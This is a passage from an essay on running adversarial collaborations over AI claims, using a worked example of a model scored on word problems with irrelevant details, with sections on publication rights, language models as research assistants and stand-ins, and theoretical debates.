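Suppose the model gets 62% of the critic's problems right and 91% of the defender's.

| | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's 100 problems | 62% | 52% to 71% |
| Defender's 100 problems | 91% | 84% to 95% |
| Average | 76.5% | 71% to 82% |
| Difference | 29 points | 18 to 40 points |

The model averaged 76.5% across the two sets but didn't score near that on either one. If its true accuracy were about the same on both, a gap of even 15 points would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, and the observed gap is nearly twice as large. A single average would put the result between the two predictions, with an interval well away from both. A reader who saw only that average would conclude that the model gets about three quarters of such problems right and that both sides had exaggerated.

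Each prediction covered every problem that fits the agreed definition, so each side's problems count against the other's claim. The defender had the chance to challenge the critic's problems and can't now dismiss them as tricks, nor can the critic dismiss the defender's problems as too easy. Both general claims have therefore failed. The model's score of 62% on the critic's problems also narrowly misses the critic's own prediction, but this is weak evidence against it, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score at least 62% about 38% of the time.

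The twins show whether the details are responsible. Suppose the model gets 94% of the critic's twins right and 96% of the defender's. The details then lowered the model's score by 32 points on the critic's problems and only 5 on the defender's, so the critic was right that irrelevant details can lower it a lot.

The two sides now look for the difference between the sets. The critic's details tend to be like the seeds on the rolls, and count the same kind of thing as the answer. The defender's tend to be like the one in this problem: "Priya buys three tickets at £12 each and pays with a £50 note. The station opened in 1987. How much change does she get?" Two assistants who haven't seen the model's answers sort the problems accordingly:

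| Irrelevant detail | Critic's problems | Defender's problems |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the same kind of thing as the answer | 36 of 73 right (49%) | 5 of 9 right (56%) |
| Anything else | 26 of 27 right (96%) | 86 of 91 right (95%) |

Within each kind of problem, the model does about equally well whoever wrote it. The two sides got different scores mainly because they wrote different mixtures, just as the share of primes determined which version of GPT-4 looked better. Overall, the model gets 50% of the problems with a similar detail right and 95% of the rest. If s is the share of problems with a similar detail, its accuracy should be about:

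0.50s + 0.95(1 − s) = 0.95 − 0.45s

The defender's 85% is then right if fewer than about 22% of problems have such details, and the critic's 60% is right if more than about 78% do. To find out which figure is closer to ordinary use, they would need a sample of the problems people send to the model.

This explanation needs another test because they found it after seeing the results. People who search through enough features of 200 problems will usually find one that seems to separate the successes from the failures. The figure of 5 out of 9 is also compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 81%. In a second round, each side should write 50 new problems of each kind and predict a score for each.

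In *Assume a can opener*, Clark, Isch and colleagues propose building this kind of search into the design. Researchers would set out the whole range of possible experiments, and each team would identify where in that range it expects its theory to explain the results better. If the critic and the defender had done this, the critic might have named details that resemble the answer, and the first round could have tested the idea properly.

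### 9. Publish whatever the result

The joint report gives both scores, the twins, the human scores and the agreed conclusions, and is released with the problems and all the model's replies. Each side then writes a separate dissent. The critic might argue that a model that subtracts rolls because they have seeds on them doesn't understand subtraction, and the defender might argue that hardly anyone asks such questions. Under the protocol by Mellers and colleagues, authors who need more space than the arbiter allows can say so in a footnote and tell readers where to find the rest. If one side withdraws and the arbiter publishes with the other, the report should describe how that happened.

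The developer may also be able to stop publication if the test used private access. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the informal understanding was that these staff would check only for confidential information, and that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledges that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

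Opponents who test the public version of a model need nobody's permission to publish. If they need private access, for example to read the model's raw reasoning, they should get the developer's written agreement to publication before the test. The agreement could give the developer two weeks to remove specified technical secrets, but no power to change or delay the scores. The published report should include the agreement, so that readers can judge how independent the test was.

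### If the other side refuses

One side can still run a fairly good test alone if the other refuses to take part. If the defender refuses, for example, the critic can take the defender's prediction from published statements, send the defender a draft plan and ask for corrections by a certain date. The critic should publish any corrections with the plan.

The critic should also make as few of the choices as possible. The critic can draw problems at random from a set the defender has already cited as evidence, and add one irrelevant sentence to each by a stated rule, rather than write them all. Someone who shares the defender's view may be willing to write some of the problems. The critic can offer a prize for the prompt that scores highest on the pilot problems, which gives strangers a reason to make the model succeed. A neutral person can run the test, and a journal can review the plan as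 a registered report.

If the critic refuses to take part, the defender can do much the same by taking the kinds of failure the critic has published and asking a sceptical colleague to write new examples of each.

These measures protect the test from most of the choices that could favour the person running it, but they can't replace the other side's own statement of which results would change its mind. If the model scores 62% where the defender's published claims implied at least 85%, the critic can fairly report that, but should not report that the defender accepted the test and lost. If the model scores 91%, the critic has to publish that too, which is easier to promise if the plan is already public.

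### Language models as assistants

Researchers have begun to use language models to help opponents design a test. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues reported one such project in June 2026 in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. People shown a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belongs to a minority. The opponents disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the group is also a minority in their own society.

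In *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) objected that an earlier paper's conclusion that social factors contribute to this overestimation came from a single experiment with White American observers. An experiment with only one group of observers can't easily show whether the effect comes from a group's place in society or from something about the faces.

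For the joint project, language models extracted the competing claims, organised them and suggested initial experiments. The researchers refined these into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. They found the extra overestimation that the earlier paper had described, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together. All four researchers who wrote the 2022 objection also co-wrote the joint paper.

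That is a better outcome than most adversarial collaborations achieve, but it is hard to know how much the language models contributed because, as Mellers and her colleagues acknowledge, they did not compare the project with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. People who agree that the effect exists can also still disagree about its cause. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, a letter in a related debate, criticises a model in which people adjust their estimates towards an expectation of no more than 50%. The model can't explain why participants who saw 45% Black faces estimated more than 50% on average.

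Other evidence is a reason for caution about AI assistance in research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared teams that checked whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but not better than teams without AI. AI assistance could still help opponents design a test, because that is a different task from checking published results.

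Mellers and her colleagues also suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. This is less convincing when the dispute is about AI, because the critic could reasonably object if the disputed model, or another model from the same company, summarised the critic's position or chose the experiments. A language model could safely list ambiguous problems for the arbiter to check, or draft a table of possible results. Both sides should approve anything it writes, and the arbiter should make the decisions.

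### Language models as stand-ins for the opponents

A more ambitious proposal is to replace the human opponents with language-model agents. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) used agents to represent three theories of how people categorize things. Each agent proposed experiments on which its theory and its rivals made different predictions. The system then chose the experiment with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should, on average, most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. After each result, the system updated the probability of each theory, and the agents interpreted the evidence and could revise their models.

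No people took part, even as experimental subjects. A computer model of one of the three theories generated the data, so the researchers knew the right answer and could see whether the system found it. They also replaced a share of the responses, from none to 40%, with random ones:

| Theory that generated the data | How often the system identified it |
|---|---|
| GCM (people compare new things with remembered examples) | Always |
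| SUSTAIN (people group similar things into clusters) | Nearly always, except with the most noise |
| RULEX (people use rules and remember exceptions) | Always without noise, but not with more than 10% random responses |

The paper's abstract mentions weaker reliability "in the hardest settings", which understates the problem with the RULEX results. With enough noise, the system came to favour a rival theory even though RULEX had produced the data. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the program that wrote the candidate models was biased towards the other two theories. Such a bias would give a supporter of RULEX good reason to reject the verdict, and it could go unnoticed in a real dispute, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

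Stand-ins also can't make commitments for the people they represent. If a language model playing the defender accepts the critic's test, the real defender can still reject it. The critic could still rehearse with the model, which might object to the burnt rolls before the defender does. The method of choosing experiments is also useful without the agents. Two human opponents could each predict the model's score on 20 kinds of word problem, then test the kinds on which their predictions differ most.

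### When no test could settle the dispute

The critic and the defender may agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model reasons. Heterodox Academy warns that adversarial collaboration probably works less well for disputes about values or concepts, or when people don't agree on what counts as evidence, though they may find a factual question in the dispute that they can test.

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, offer a template for the part that remains. They designed it for philosophy and the foundations of physics, where one person defends a theory and another criticises it:

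1. The two identify the theory's weak points and agree on what kind of argument would change their minds.
2. The critic writes the strongest version of the theory in the critic's own words and practises defending it, while the advocate corrects mistakes.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that they don't rest on a misunderstanding.
4. The advocate answers, using only ideas already in the published theory. They repeat this step and the previous one as often as necessary.
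5. They finish when the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument has answered an objection, or when the advocate concedes that the theory needs revision or new ideas.

The second step is the most useful addition for disputes about AI. A critic defending the view that a model reasons would have to say what the model should do with the seeds on the rolls, and might discover that the view allows for occasional mistakes. The advocate could then defend the view that right answers are never enough to show reasoning.

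McQueen and Müller have tried this on each other's theories. In one project, McQueen defended a proposal, developed with Chalmers, about how consciousness might cause quantum states to collapse. Müller questioned whether anyone could test it. With the physicist Ian Durham as mediator, they worked out a minimal case and found that the proposal needed a surprisingly large number of extra terms in its equations. In the other, McQueen criticised a theory of Müller's. They report only these two trials and developed the template partly from them, so people who didn't help to write it still need to test it.

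McQueen and Müller consider a collaboration publishable only if it goes well beyond the existing literature. If the advocate answers every objection easily, they count the attempt as not yet successful, and readers may never learn that the theory survived. This conflicts with the rule of publishing whatever the result, and could make theories look weaker than they are. The two participants also decide for themselves whether an argument is new enough, since a mediator is optional. Opponents in a dispute about AI could avoid both problems by asking an outside philosopher to judge novelty and publishing a short report even when nothing changed.
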